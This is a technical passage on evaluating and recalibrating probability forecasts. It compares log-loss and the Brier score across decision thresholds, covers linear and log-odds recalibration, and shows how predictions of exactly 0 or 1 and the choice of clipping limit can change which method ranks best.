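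Douven and Marjieh (2026) used a large set of human probability judgements to test which score best predicts whether a person makes correct yes/no judgements when they accept a claim only if its probability passes a threshold. The spherical score did best at lower thresholds, and a rule called Power 3 did best at higher ones. The spherical score is a proper score that MacKay describes as penalising errors most heavily near 50%. Log-loss and the Brier score were rarely the best. This is unsurprising, because both average over all thresholds, and it suggests that someone who knows the threshold shouldn't rely on either.

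### Matching the score to the use

When the relevant thresholds are known, the most direct approach is to score methods on those thresholds alone. Flores and colleagues show a simple way to do this. For users whose thresholds are spread evenly between a and b, methods can be compared by clipping every prediction to [a, b] and computing the Brier score as usual. (Calculating the full average loss also requires a correction and a rescaling, but these are the same for every method.) Clipping before computing log-loss restricts the comparison to the same range but weights the thresholds as log-loss does. Either score is proper but not strictly proper, since it ignores differences between forecasts that are both below a or both above b.

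Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer when a patient's risk is high enough. Guidelines set that threshold at anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four risk models, one of which they had trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%. That model was the worst of the four on both ordinary scores, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, and a log-loss of 0.193 against about 0.156. On thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best under either weighting, with an average loss nearly a fifth lower. A clinic that chose by either log-loss or the Brier score would therefore have rejected the model that performed best at the recommended thresholds.

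Often nobody knows the thresholds that precisely, and the choice is between the two standard scores.

**Rare, severe events.** Log-loss is the better choice if some users will act on small risks. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether. Like Hoessly, he gives an example in which a forecast of 0 gets the better expected Brier score, although the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the other forecast is 1 in 400. He considers this ranking plainly wrong, but which forecast is better depends on the thresholds at which users act. The forecast of 0 misleads people with thresholds below 0.1%, while the other misleads people with thresholds between 0.1% and 0.25%, a wider range. Jewson's objection is right for a flood insurer but doesn't apply to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

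*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, likewise suggests log-loss where missing a rare event should be heavily penalised. But log-loss gives thresholds near 100% as much weight as those near 0%, and people prepare for earthquakes at probabilities well below 99%. MacKay describes a proper score for that situation. Written as a loss, it is p if there is no earthquake and p − 1 − ln p if there is one. Its weight at threshold c is 1/c, which is large near 0 and falls to 1 at c = 1.

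Log-loss is the right score for a gambler who stakes money to maximise long-run growth, a strategy called Kelly betting. If the gambler's probability for an event is p and the bookmaker's odds imply a probability of b, each bet multiplies the gambler's bank by p/b when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) when it doesn't. MacKay explains that the logarithm of this multiplier is the bookmaker's log-loss minus the gambler's. Suppose the true probability is 60%, the gambler believes 70% and the bookmaker offers odds based on 50%. Both are wrong by ten percentage points, so they have the same expected Brier score, but the gambler's expected log-loss is higher and their bank will typically shrink to about 9% of its starting value over 1,000 bets.

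The same reasoning applies if the probabilities will be used to compare likelihoods. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) builds on it to assess forecasts that change over time, such as the chance of winning a game in progress. The method treats competing models as bettors who wager against each other as their forecasts update. In simulations, this generally identified the correct model better than average log-loss or the average Brier score did. Recalibration studies usually have one prediction per case, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

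**Middling thresholds.** If most users will act at thresholds between 10% and 90%, the Brier score fits better than log-loss, because 80% of its weight is in that range. It is also better than accuracy, which counts only the threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and at two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes/no classifiers reported accuracy. A single threshold can hide large differences between forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* combines forecasts of 30% and 80% using several formulas, with results from 55% to 86%, and a user with a threshold of 50% would act on all of them.

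The Brier score is usually steadier than log-loss on small test sets, because a single case can change it only by a limited amount. In the simulations in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, log-loss had much wider error bars for some methods, especially random forests (averages of many decision trees), which often gave extreme probabilities. The conclusions were largely the same under both scores. Hoessly points out that the Brier score also varies by chance around its expected value when there are few cases.

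The Brier score's lower variability is a weak reason to choose it when users act at low risk thresholds. It varies less partly because it gives so little weight to the errors that matter to those users. A test set of 200 cases probably can't show which of two methods handles a 0.5% risk better, even with a precise Brier score. It is better to keep log-loss, check whether two or three cases account for the difference between the methods, and call the result undecided if they do.

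Wrong labels distort the observed rate near 100%, just as they did in the earlier example of a 0.1% risk. If the true probability is 99.9% and 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the data will show the event happening 98.9% of the time (0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.98902). One forecaster correctly says 99.9% and another says 99%.

| | Log-loss, says 99.9% | Log-loss, says 99% | Brier, says 99.9% | Brier, says 99% |
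|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels right | 0.0079 | 0.0146 | 0.00100 | 0.00108 |
| 1% of labels wrong | 0.0768 | 0.0605 | 0.01096 | 0.01086 |

With clean labels, the correct forecaster's log-loss is about half the other's. With 1% of labels wrong, the correct forecaster scores worse than the other on both metrics, by about 27% on log-loss and about 1% on the Brier score. The Brier gap would be too small to distinguish from noise on most test sets, but the log-loss gap might not be.

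Where labels are this unreliable, the data can't support judgements about probabilities beyond 99%. The Brier score is the safer main score unless people can recheck the cases with the largest losses. They should recheck those cases for every method in the comparison, since correcting labels only where a favoured method did badly would bias the result.

### What to write down first

Before anyone scores a method on the test set, the plan should name one main score to rank the methods and justify it by stating who will act on the probabilities and at roughly what thresholds. For example, "the hospital will order a cheap test at a 2% risk" is a reason for choosing log-loss that others can dispute, unlike "log-loss is standard".

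The other score should be secondary and reported for every method, whatever the results. If the two scores rank the methods differently, the best method is still the one with the better main score, and Murphy curves can show which users would be better off with the runner-up. If the plan allows the secondary score to be used instead when the main result is "unclear", researchers can again choose the score after seeing the results.

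The plan should also include the clipping rule, as the artificial forecasts of Merkle and Steyvers show. The same limits should apply to every method and to the uncorrected predictions. Clipping to [ε, 1 − ε] amounts to ignoring users with thresholds outside that range, so the thresholds named in the plan restrict the choice of ε. For example, a hospital that acts when the predicted probability reaches 2% can't set ε to 5%.

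## Linear recalibration and keeping predictions inside [0,1]

The simplest recalibration is a straight line, which replaces each probability p with a + b·p. Ordinary least squares chooses the a and b that minimise the average of (a + b·p − y)² over the calibration set, and that average is the Brier score of the recalibrated predictions. *The Probability Anomaly Correlation and Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2016) presents this regression as a direct way to minimise the Brier score and applies it to seasonal forecasts of sea surface temperature.

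Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

b = cov(p, y) / var(p) and a = ȳ − b·p̄,

where p̄ is the average prediction, ȳ is the fraction of events that happened, and cov and var are the covariance and variance. Substituting for a turns the line into ȳ + b(p − p̄). The average recalibrated prediction therefore equals the observed event rate, and b sets how far the individual predictions spread around it. Overconfident predictions need a slope below 1 and underconfident ones a slope above 1. If a model is ten percentage points too high everywhere, b is 1 and a is −0.1.

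Suppose a model gave 1,000 calibration cases a probability of 30%, and 240 of those events happened. It gave another 1,000 cases 70%, and 760 happened. The model is underconfident, and the least-squares line goes exactly through both observed rates:

−0.15 + 1.3p.

It maps 30% to 24% and 70% to 76%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1860 to 0.1824.

On the calibration set, a fitted line a + bp can't have a worse Brier score than the original predictions p (a = 0, b = 1) or the base rate ȳ (a = ȳ, b = 0), because both are lines of the same form. Its score there is ȳ(1 − ȳ)(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. On new cases, the line can score worse than either, and some predictions may take values that didn't occur in the calibration set.

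### Which lines always give valid probabilities

Any line can be rewritten as

a + b·p = (1 − p)·a + p·(a + b).

The recalibrated prediction a + bp is a weighted average of a, the output at p = 0, and a + b, the output at p = 1, so it always lies between those two values. The line therefore gives a valid probability for every p in [0,1] exactly when a and a + b both lie in [0,1].

A line that corrects underconfidence by stretching the predictions has a slope above 1. It maps [0,1] to an interval longer than 1, so some inputs give values outside [0,1]. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount has the same problem. For example, subtracting ten percentage points from a forecast of 5% gives −5%.

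Pulling predictions towards a base rate m is always valid. The formula is

(1 − b)m + b·p, with b between 0 and 1,

which is an average of two probabilities and so must be a probability itself. Primo, Ferro and colleagues, in *Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts of Binary Events*, show that several methods used in climate forecasting are lines like this. They tested one on three-day-ahead forecasts of wet winter days in Reading, England, where the original probability was the fraction of 50 runs of a weather model that predicted rain. The base rate was 54% and the fitted slope was 0.48, so the recalibrated forecasts could only range from about 28% to 76%.

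Valid outputs can still be badly calibrated. In the years used for fitting, the weather model gave wet days an average probability of 81%, and the line lowers that average only to 67%, still 13 points too high. A line that must leave the base rate unchanged can't lower every forecast. Primo and colleagues also warn that, because the range is narrower, an alarm with a threshold above the highest possible output will never go off. Here, an alarm set at 80% would have that problem.

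Stretching is sometimes the right correction, particularly for averages of several people's forecasts. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) analyzes averaging experts' forecasts and then multiplying the average's distance from the prior (the probability before any of the experts' evidence) by a constant factor above 1. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the experts' information, this method gives a better performance guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior. The adjusted forecast is a linear function of the average with a slope above 1, so it can fall outside [0,1]. With a prior of 30% and a factor of 1.5, an average forecast of 80% would become 105%.

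### How the scores treat an impossible probability

The line −0.15 + 1.3p turns 0.95 into 1.085 and 0.05 into −0.085. Only inputs between about 0.115 and 0.885 give outputs inside [0,1]. All 2,000 calibration cases had predictions of 30% or 70%, so none of them would have revealed the problem.

The Brier formula still gives a score for a prediction of 1.085. If the event happens, the score is 0.0072, the same as for a forecast of 91.5%. If it doesn't, the score is 1.177, which is worse than any valid forecast can get. The average over a test set can look normal even when it includes predictions like this.

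Log-loss fails more dangerously on a prediction of 1.085. If the event happens, the loss is −ln 1.085, or about −0.08, which is better than the zero a forecaster gets for being certain and right. If the event doesn't happen, the loss is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of 1 − 1.085, or −0.085.

Log-loss is undefined when a forecast is above 1 and the event doesn't happen. Some programs stop with an error, and others return a missing value. If the program then averages only the cases that have a score, it drops these failures and keeps the negative losses from the events that did happen. Suppose 95 of 100 events given 95% happen. The original forecasts have an average log-loss of 0.199, but replacing them with the impossible value of 1.085 would give −0.08, and an even steeper line would score lower still. So it helps to count how many values each method puts outside [0,1]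 before computing either score.

### Clipping the line or constraining the fit

The quickest fix is to clip the outputs to [0,1], so that 1.085 becomes 1 and −0.085 becomes 0. Clipping never raises the Brier score on any test set, because it moves every prediction it changes closer to the outcome. An output above 1 is too high whether the outcome is 0 or 1, so lowering it to 1 reduces its squared error. Raising a negative output to 0 also reduces its squared error, because a negative output is too low for either outcome.

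Log-loss can still be infinite, because the clipped line turns every input above about 88.5% into exactly 100%. Suppose that 98% of the events forecast at 95% happen. The expected Brier score is 0.0200 for the clipped forecast of 100% and 0.0205 for the original 95%, so clipping looks slightly better than leaving these forecasts unchanged. But it raises the expected log-loss from 0.110 to infinity. With 100 such cases in the test set, there is an 87% chance that at least one event does not happen, which makes the average log-loss infinite. Clipping to a slightly narrower interval avoids this, but the log-loss then depends on the chosen limit, as discussed in "Handling predictions of exactly 0 or 1".

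Clipping also discards information, since an event given 89% and one given 99% both end up at 100%.

Another option is to minimise the same squared error using only values of a and b for which a and a + b lie in [0,1]. In the example, the best such line is a = 0, b = 1, which leaves every prediction unchanged. The clipped line still keeps the improvement at 30% and 70%.

This constraint is stricter than necessary if some inputs can't occur. If a system only ever gives probabilities between 20% and 80%, it is enough to check the outputs at those two endpoints. For example, −0.15 + 1.3p passes because it gives 11% and 89%. But the range must be a known limit of the system, not just the range observed in the calibration set.

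In *Combination of Multimodel Probabilistic Forecasts Using an Optimal Weighting System*, Chen and van den Dool use looser constraints to combine probabilities from up to eight climate models. They choose the weights by minimising the Brier score plus a penalty for weights far from equal, drop any model whose weight is negative, and keep the sum of the weights between 0.9 and 1.05. Each weight multiplies the difference between a model's probability and a base rate of one third. With a sum of 1.05, the combined forecast could in principle reach −1.7% or 103.3%, so the constraints keep forecasts from going far outside [0,1] but don't guarantee that they stay inside it.

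### Fitting the line by log-loss

Someone whose main score is log-loss could choose a and b to minimise log-loss instead of squared error. Predictions can still fall outside [0,1], even though log-loss heavily penalises false certainty. In the example, the log-loss fit is also −0.15 + 1.3p, because that line reproduces both observed rates exactly. It turns a prediction of 95% into 1.085, but the calibration set contains no case at 95%, so the fit does not penalise that value.

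Cases near the ends of the range don't necessarily keep the outputs within [0,1] either. If every calibration event with a prediction above 90% happened, raising those outputs above 1 can lower the total log-loss, because the losses there are negative. The fit therefore needs an explicit constraint on a and a + b. The line that Primo and colleagues tested has a built-in constraint, because their method chooses the weight that minimises log-loss but allows only slopes between 0 and 1.

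When the calibration set contains many different predictions, the log-loss and Brier fits will usually differ. The log-loss fit gives more weight to errors where the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so it may fit better there and slightly worse in the middle.

### A straight line on log-odds

The range problem disappears if the line is drawn on a different scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, and they run over all real numbers as p runs from 0 to 1. Platt scaling on log-odds fits a line on that scale,

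ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = α + β ln(p/(1 − p)),

and converts the result back to a probability:

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − β ln(p/(1 − p)))).

This last step turns any number the line returns into a value between 0 and 1. The usual fit minimises log-loss on the calibration set.

In the example, α is 0 and β is about 1.36. The curve goes through the same two observed rates as the straight line, and the methods differ only elsewhere:

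| Original prediction | Line on probabilities | Line, clipped | Line on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 90% | 102% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 108.5% | 100% | 98.2% |

The log-odds map turns 95% into 98.2%, which is a valid probability but still an extrapolation. If events given 95% happen 95% of the time, the map makes those predictions worse, adding 0.001 to the expected Brier score and 0.020 to the expected log-loss. Only calibration cases with predictions near 95% could show how often those events happen.

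Research on human forecasts knows the same function as the *linear log-odds* map. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, write it as

p′ = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The two formulas are identical. Taking exponentials on both sides of the Platt equation shows that the new odds p′/(1 − p′) are e^α times the old odds raised to the power β. Writing δ for e^α and γ for β, and solving for p′, gives the second formula. Guthrie and Franck note that fitting this formula by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising log-loss, is a specialised form of logistic regression. The shift δ makes the average prediction match the observed event rate, and the slope γ spreads the predictions out or draws them together.

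With δ = 1 and γ = 1, the map returns every prediction unchanged. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, use this to test whether predictions need recalibrating. They take twice the difference between the total log-loss of the original predictions and that of the fitted ones. For yes/no outcomes, a value above 5.99 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. The 2,000 cases in the example give 35.8. With the same observed rates but only 200 cases, the value would be 3.6, and the apparent underconfidence could easily be chance. Vennos and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex in ln δ and γ, so a fitting algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

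Some methods fix α at 0 and fit only the slope, as temperature scaling does. This always stretches or shrinks predictions around 50%, which may be the wrong centre. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) considers forecasters who share a prior of, say, 70%. If their average forecast is 60%, their evidence points against the event, yet stretching away from 50% with a slope of 1.36 raises the forecast to 63%. Stretching away from 70% with the same slope lowers it to 56%. A fitted intercept can move the centre to 70%, but it has to use the same centre for every question. Peker and Wilkening estimate a separate centre for each question by asking forecasters to predict the others' average forecast.

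Platt scaling can also take the probability p as its input, and Berta and colleagues test both versions. (The section "How rankings of calibration methods change in published benchmarks" gives the ranks of both.) With p as the input, the outputs stay in range, but no choice of slope and intercept returns the original predictions, so the method will distort a model that was already well calibrated. In the example, it fits 30% and 70% perfectly but lowers 95% to 93% and 100% to 94.7%.

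### Rain in Reading again

Primo and colleagues also applied logistic regression on log-odds to their rain forecasts. Over five winters not used for fitting, the Brier scores were 0.308 for the original forecasts, 0.252 for the base rate, 0.240 for the line through the base rate and 0.209 for logistic regression. They conclude that logistic regression is preferable to linear methods.

Much of the gap between the last two scores, though, probably comes from requiring the line to leave the base rate unchanged. With the same slope of 0.48 but a free intercept, the line would have had an intercept of about 0.15 and still given valid outputs for every input, from 15% to 63%. Moving all the forecasts by a constant changes the Brier score only through the square of the average error, so the published averages are enough to calculate the new score. It is about 0.22, which is closer to the score for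 logistic regression than to the score for the line they tested. For a model that is overconfident and biased upwards, an ordinary least-squares line may do nearly as well as a curve.

Primo and colleagues' logistic regression also had to deal with the main weakness of log-odds, which is that they are infinite for predictions of exactly 0 or 1. On some days, all 50 runs of the weather model predicted rain and it stayed dry. Any positive slope leaves a 100% forecast at 100%, so a single such failure in the calibration set makes the log-loss infinite and the fit breaks down. They avoided this by first pulling the forecasts towards the base rate and then fitting the logistic curve to the adjusted forecasts, which were never above 76%.

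### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Turner and colleagues (2014) compared the two scales using forecasts from 1,401 volunteers, who used a website to estimate the chances of events such as a Greek default. Each of the 176 questions was about whether an event would happen by a given date. Every recalibration model used the linear log-odds map, so the study didn't test the line a + b·p. The models differed in whether the researchers recalibrated before or after averaging people's forecasts, and in whether they averaged probabilities or log-odds.

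They replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999. They then fitted each model on 90% of the questions and scored it on the remaining 10%, repeating this with different splits until every question had been used for testing.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
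| Recalibrate each forecast, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| As above, with a separate map for each person | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The order of averaging and recalibrating matters in the first two rows because the map is curved on the probability scale, so averaging the recalibrated forecasts gives a different result from recalibrating the average. On the log-odds scale the map is a straight line, so the order makes no difference if everyone has the same map.

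Averaging log-odds after recalibration beat the simple average on 86% of the questions. Giving each person a separate map produced a slightly better average score than using a shared map, but did worse on 131 of the 176 questions. Its advantage came from a few questions, and Turner and colleagues preferred the simpler model. They report that the logarithmic score led to the same conclusions, which is less surprising because they had already moved the forecasts of 0 and 1 inwards.

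The best simple model had a fitted slope of 1.16, which is a mild stretch, but its shift δ was 0.50, which halves the odds. An individual forecast of 50% became 33%, one of 10% became 4%, and one of 90% became 86%. Most of the events in the study didn't happen, and the volunteers had overestimated the chance that they would. A map fitted to these questions would lower forecasts just as much on a set where most events do happen, so it needs refitting when the kind of question changes.

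## Handling predictions of exactly 0 or 1

Turner and colleagues replaced their volunteers' forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting anything. Log-loss requires some rule like this because if even one event forecast at exactly 0 occurs, the average becomes infinite and the method ranks last, however well it did on the other forecasts. Some of the most popular recalibration methods also routinely produce forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

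### Where the zeros come from

Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by predicted probability, then replaces every prediction in a bin with the fraction of cases in that bin where the event occurred. Berta and colleagues use ten bins, either equally wide or with equal numbers of cases. If the event never occurred in a bin, the calibrated prediction is exactly 0, and this can easily happen by chance. A bin of 20 cases with a true event rate of 5% has a 36% chance of containing no events.

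Isotonic regression forms its own groups. It starts by sorting the calibration cases by prediction and giving each case its own outcome, 0 or 1, as its value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up the list, it merges the two and gives the merged group the average of its outcomes. It repeats this until the values never decrease. Here are the steps for eight cases:

| Original prediction | 3% | 8% | 15% | 22% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
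|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After three | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The cases at 15% and 22% merge first, because the outcome is 1 at 15% and 0 at 22%. Their average of 1/2 is still higher than the 0 at 40%, so that case joins them. Then the cases at 55% and 70% merge, and the values no longer decrease.

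The cases at 3% and 8% never merge, because a group merges with the next one up only if its own value is higher, and no value is lower than 0. In general, every calibration case ranked below the lowest-ranked event gets 0, and every case ranked above the highest-ranked non-event gets 1. The fit has no 0s or 1s only if the lowest-ranked case is an event and the highest-ranked case is a non-event. A model that ranks cases well therefore tends to get more 0s and 1s.

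Some of the zeros that isotonic regression predicts will be close to the true risk, but others result from chance. If the lowest-ranked cases all have a 2% risk, an average of 49 non-events come before the first event, and isotonic regression gives each of those non-events a prediction of 0.

Fitting by log-loss instead of squared error gives the same function. Vovk and Petej (2012) explain in *Venn-Abers Predictors* that the same merging steps also find the non-decreasing function with the highest likelihood, and therefore the lowest log-loss. The zeros add no log-loss on the calibration set, where none of those cases happened, but they can on new cases. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) argue in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that, under realistic assumptions, a large enough test set will almost certainly contain an event that the model scored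 below every calibration case, which makes the average log-loss infinite. The test set needn't be very large. If 300 test cases get a 0 and their true rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one event is 78%.

Centred isotonic regression removes only some of the zeros. It places each group's value at the group's average prediction and draws straight lines between those points. In the example, the group with value 0 is placed at 5.5% and the next group at about 25.7%, so a prediction of 8% becomes 4%. A prediction of 3% is below the lowest point, so it still becomes 0. The remaining zeros probably contributed to the method's poor log-loss in the benchmark.

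Clipping a straight line to [0,1], as in the previous section, also produces exact zeros and ones, and so does rounding. A file that stores probabilities to two decimal places turns everything below 0.5% into 0. Computers also round, more coarsely near 1 than near 0. In single precision (32 bits per number), a probability becomes exactly 1 once its log-odds pass about 17, but it can shrink to roughly 10⁻⁴⁵ before it becomes 0. Berta and colleagues store their benchmark's predictions in this format and note that very confident ones can become exactly 0 or 1. Vovk and Petej got infinite log-losses from plain logistic regression on three datasets for the same reason, although its formula never gives 0 or 1.

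Exact zeros can also cause problems when calculating expected calibration error. The code often uses bins that exclude their lower end, so a prediction of exactly 0 belongs to no bin and may be left out of the calculation. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) explicitly put these predictions in the first bin because some recalibration methods return exact zeros.

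### How the clipping limit decides the ranking

Suppose two recalibration methods differ only on 300 test cases, and the event occurs in only one of them. Method A assigns all 300 a probability of 0, and method B assigns them 2%. The summed Brier score over these cases is 1.00 for A and 1.08 for B, so A scores slightly better.

B's summed log-loss is 9.95. A's is infinite, unless someone clips its predictions to [ε, 1 − ε], and then it depends on ε:

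| ε | A's summed log-loss | B's summed log-loss | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.61 | 9.95 | A |
| 0.001 | 7.21 | 9.95 | A |
| 0.0001 | 9.24 | 9.95 | A |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 9.95 | B |
| no clipping | infinite | 9.95 | B |

The ranking of the methods flips near ε = 0.00005, even though the methods and data are the same in every row. A researcher could justify an ε of 0.001 or 0.00001 equally well as "a small number for numerical stability".

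Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2.3 to the loss on the one event and, once ε is small, barely reduces the loss on the other 299 cases. A's total loss is lowest, at 6.70, when ε = 1/300, the observed event rate in these test cases. Choosing ε to minimise the test loss would therefore amount to recalibrating A on the test set.

B wins if events happen more often than a break-even rate, which depends on the metric. On the Brier score, this rate is 1%, halfway between the two forecasts. On log-loss, it is 0.64% with ε = 0.001 and 0.26% with ε = 0.00001. The observed rate is 0.33%, so on log-loss A wins with the larger ε and B wins with the smaller one. A single event can also change the winner on log-loss. If two of the 300 cases had happened instead of one, B would have won even with ε = 0.001 (13.8 against 14.1), though A would still have won on the Brier score. If none had happened,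 A would have won on log-loss at every ε in the table.

One response is to leave log-loss unclipped and accept the infinite value. There is a good case for this, since a method that gives an event probability 0 assigns zero likelihood to any data in which it happens. But a method with one false zero then gets the same infinite score as a method with fifty. Berta and colleagues make the Brier score their main measure partly because log-loss can be infinite. That is a reasonable way to keep a benchmark usable, but it doesn't help a user for whom the difference between 0 and 0.3% matters.

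### Changing the predictions or changing the score

Clipping, such as changing a forecast of 0 to 0.1%, can happen in the calibration method or in the scoring code. If the method clips, the doctor sees 0.1% and the score is computed on that number. If only the scoring code clips, the doctor still sees 0, so the published log-loss is for a forecast that nobody received. A researcher who wants to report the clipped score has to clip the forecasts that doctors see as well.

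Clipping in the scoring code also changes what the score rewards. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that when reports must lie in [ε, 1 − ε], the report with the lowest expected log-loss is the true probability moved to the nearest allowed value. For example, if the true probability is 0.02% and ε is 0.1%, the best report is 0.1%. This result follows from the sign of the derivative in the first section.

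If the scoring code does the clipping, every report from 0 to 0.1% gets the same score. Like the clipped scores of Flores and colleagues, this score is proper but not strictly proper, so it doesn't penalise a report of 0 when the true probability is 0.02%. When the true probability is inside the clipping limits, reporting it is still the only way to get the best expected score.

Capping the loss is worse than clipping the predictions because it can give a forecast of 0 a better score than the true probability. Suppose the code replaces any loss above 6.91 (which is −ln 0.001) with 6.91. A forecast of 0 then has a loss of 6.91 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.0069, while a forecast of 0.1% has an expected loss of 0.0079. Clipping predictions at 0.001 avoids this because a forecast of 0 then also has a loss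 of 0.001 each time the event doesn't happen. Dropping infinite losses from the average is worse than capping them, because a forecast of 0 then gets no penalty even when the event happens.

Clipping also sets a lower bound on the average log-loss. Li clips predictions at 0.001 and 0.999 in experiments on combining the verdicts of language-model judges, so even a perfect forecaster can't get below 0.001. Some of the average log-losses in those experiments are about 0.006, and differences of a few thousandths are hard to interpret without knowing the lower bound.

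### Alternatives to clipping

**Mixing with a constant.** The line from the previous section, which pulls predictions towards a base rate by mixing them with a constant, also removes zeros and ones, even if the constant's weight w is small. With w = 0.002 and a constant of 50%, a prediction of 0 becomes 0.1% and one of 5% becomes 5.09%. Unlike clipping, mixing never turns two different predictions into the same one. Ensemble temperature scaling, which Berta and colleagues test, also mixes in a constant. It takes a weighted average of the original probability, a temperature-scaled version and 50%, with weights that minimise log-loss on the calibration set.

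Fitting the weight w on the same calibration set as the isotonic regression always gives w = 0, because the mixed function is still non-decreasing and isotonic regression already has the lowest log-loss of any non-decreasing function on those cases. The weight therefore has to be fitted on other data or chosen in advance.

**Adding pseudo-counts.** If the event happened in k of a group's n cases, this method predicts (k + 1)/(n + 2) instead of k/n, as though the group contained one more event and one more non-event. Unlike adjustments with a fixed ε or a fixed w, this one depends on how much evidence there is. A group with no events gets a prediction of 0.66% if it has 150 cases and 4.5% if it has 20.

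If A's zeros had come from a calibration group of 150, this rule would give A a summed log-loss of 7.00 and a summed Brier score just under 1.00. A would then beat B on both scores, without anyone having to choose ε. If the zeros had come from a group of 20, the totals would be 17.0 and 1.53, and A would lose on both. The rule pulls predictions for small groups towards 50%, which is far too high for a rare event. In that case, it is usually better to add s pseudo-cases at the base rate b, which gives (k + sb)/(n + s).

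With isotonic regression, pseudo-counts can also put the groups out of order. A group with no events in 2 cases gets a prediction of 25%, while the next group up, with one event in 20, gets 9%. Vovk and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that avoids this by adding, before merging, one artificial event below all the cases and one artificial non-event above them. In the eight-case example, the five lowest predictions then become 1/3 and the three highest become 1/2. This removes the zeros and ones but also most of the ranking, because two artificial cases are a large addition to eight real ones.

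Platt's original method of fitting a logistic curve makes a similar adjustment. With 900 non-events and 100 events in the calibration set, it replaces the outcomes 0 and 1 with targets of 1/902 (0.11%) and 101/102 (99.0%), so pushing predictions to exactly 0 or 1 does not improve the fit.

**Venn-Abers prediction.** Vovk and Petej add the new case to the calibration set twice, once as a non-event and once as an event, and run isotonic regression each time. The new case gets a value p₀ from the first run and p₁ from the second. To get a single probability, they use

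p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the new case in the example has a prediction of 5%. Labelling it a non-event gives p₀ = 0. Labelling it an event merges it with the cases from 8% to 40%, making a group with two events in five cases, so p₁ = 0.4. The combined probability is 0.4/1.4, or 29%, whereas plain isotonic regression gives 0. The wide gap between p₀ and p₁ also shows that eight cases give very little information about this one. The gap narrows with more data. For example, if the new case ranks below 300 non-events, and events are reasonably common above them, then p₁ is 1/301 and the combined probability is 1/302.

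The formula minimizes the larger of two possible increases in log-loss. If the event doesn't happen, using p instead of p₀ increases the log-loss by ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)), and if it does, using p instead of p₁ increases it by ln(p₁/p). The larger increase is smallest when the two are equal, and solving for p gives the formula. The same argument for the Brier score gives p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2, which is 32% in the example. Vovk and colleagues found virtually no difference between the two formulas in their experiments.

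The log-loss version can't return 0 or 1. With k₀ non-events and k₁ events in the calibration set, its output lies between 1/(k₀ + 2) and 1 − 1/(k₁ + 2), which are the same as Platt's targets. For 900 non-events and 100 events, those limits are 0.11% and 99.0%.

Vovk and colleagues tested the methods on census data, with 4,000 cases for training, 1,000 for calibration and 43,842 for testing. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale and natural logarithms, some of their results are:

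| Model | Score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Brier | 0.1168 | 0.1082 | 0.1078 |
| | Log-loss | 0.384 | infinite | 0.335 |
| Bagged decision trees | Brier | 0.1056 | 0.1038 | 0.1031 |
| | Log-loss | 0.343 | infinite | 0.328 |
| Logistic regression | Brier | 0.1118 | 0.1104 | 0.1094 |
| | Log-loss | 0.354 | infinite | 0.345 |

Isotonic regression beats Platt scaling on the Brier score for all three models but comes last on log-loss for all three. Venn-Abers prediction uses the same merging steps and has only slightly better Brier scores, yet it has the best log-loss in every row. This suggests that isotonic regression's problem here is mostly at the ends of the curve and that fixing it doesn't worsen the Brier score. Vovk and colleagues considered clipping ad hoc and didn't use it, so their table doesn't show how much of the log-loss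 gap a sensible ε would have closed.

For isotonic regression and binning, a correction that depends on group size seems better than a fixed ε, because a zero based on 20 cases is weaker evidence than one based on 2,000. Zeros that come from people or from rounding have no group to count, so clipping or mixing is the practical choice.

### What scikit-learn does by default

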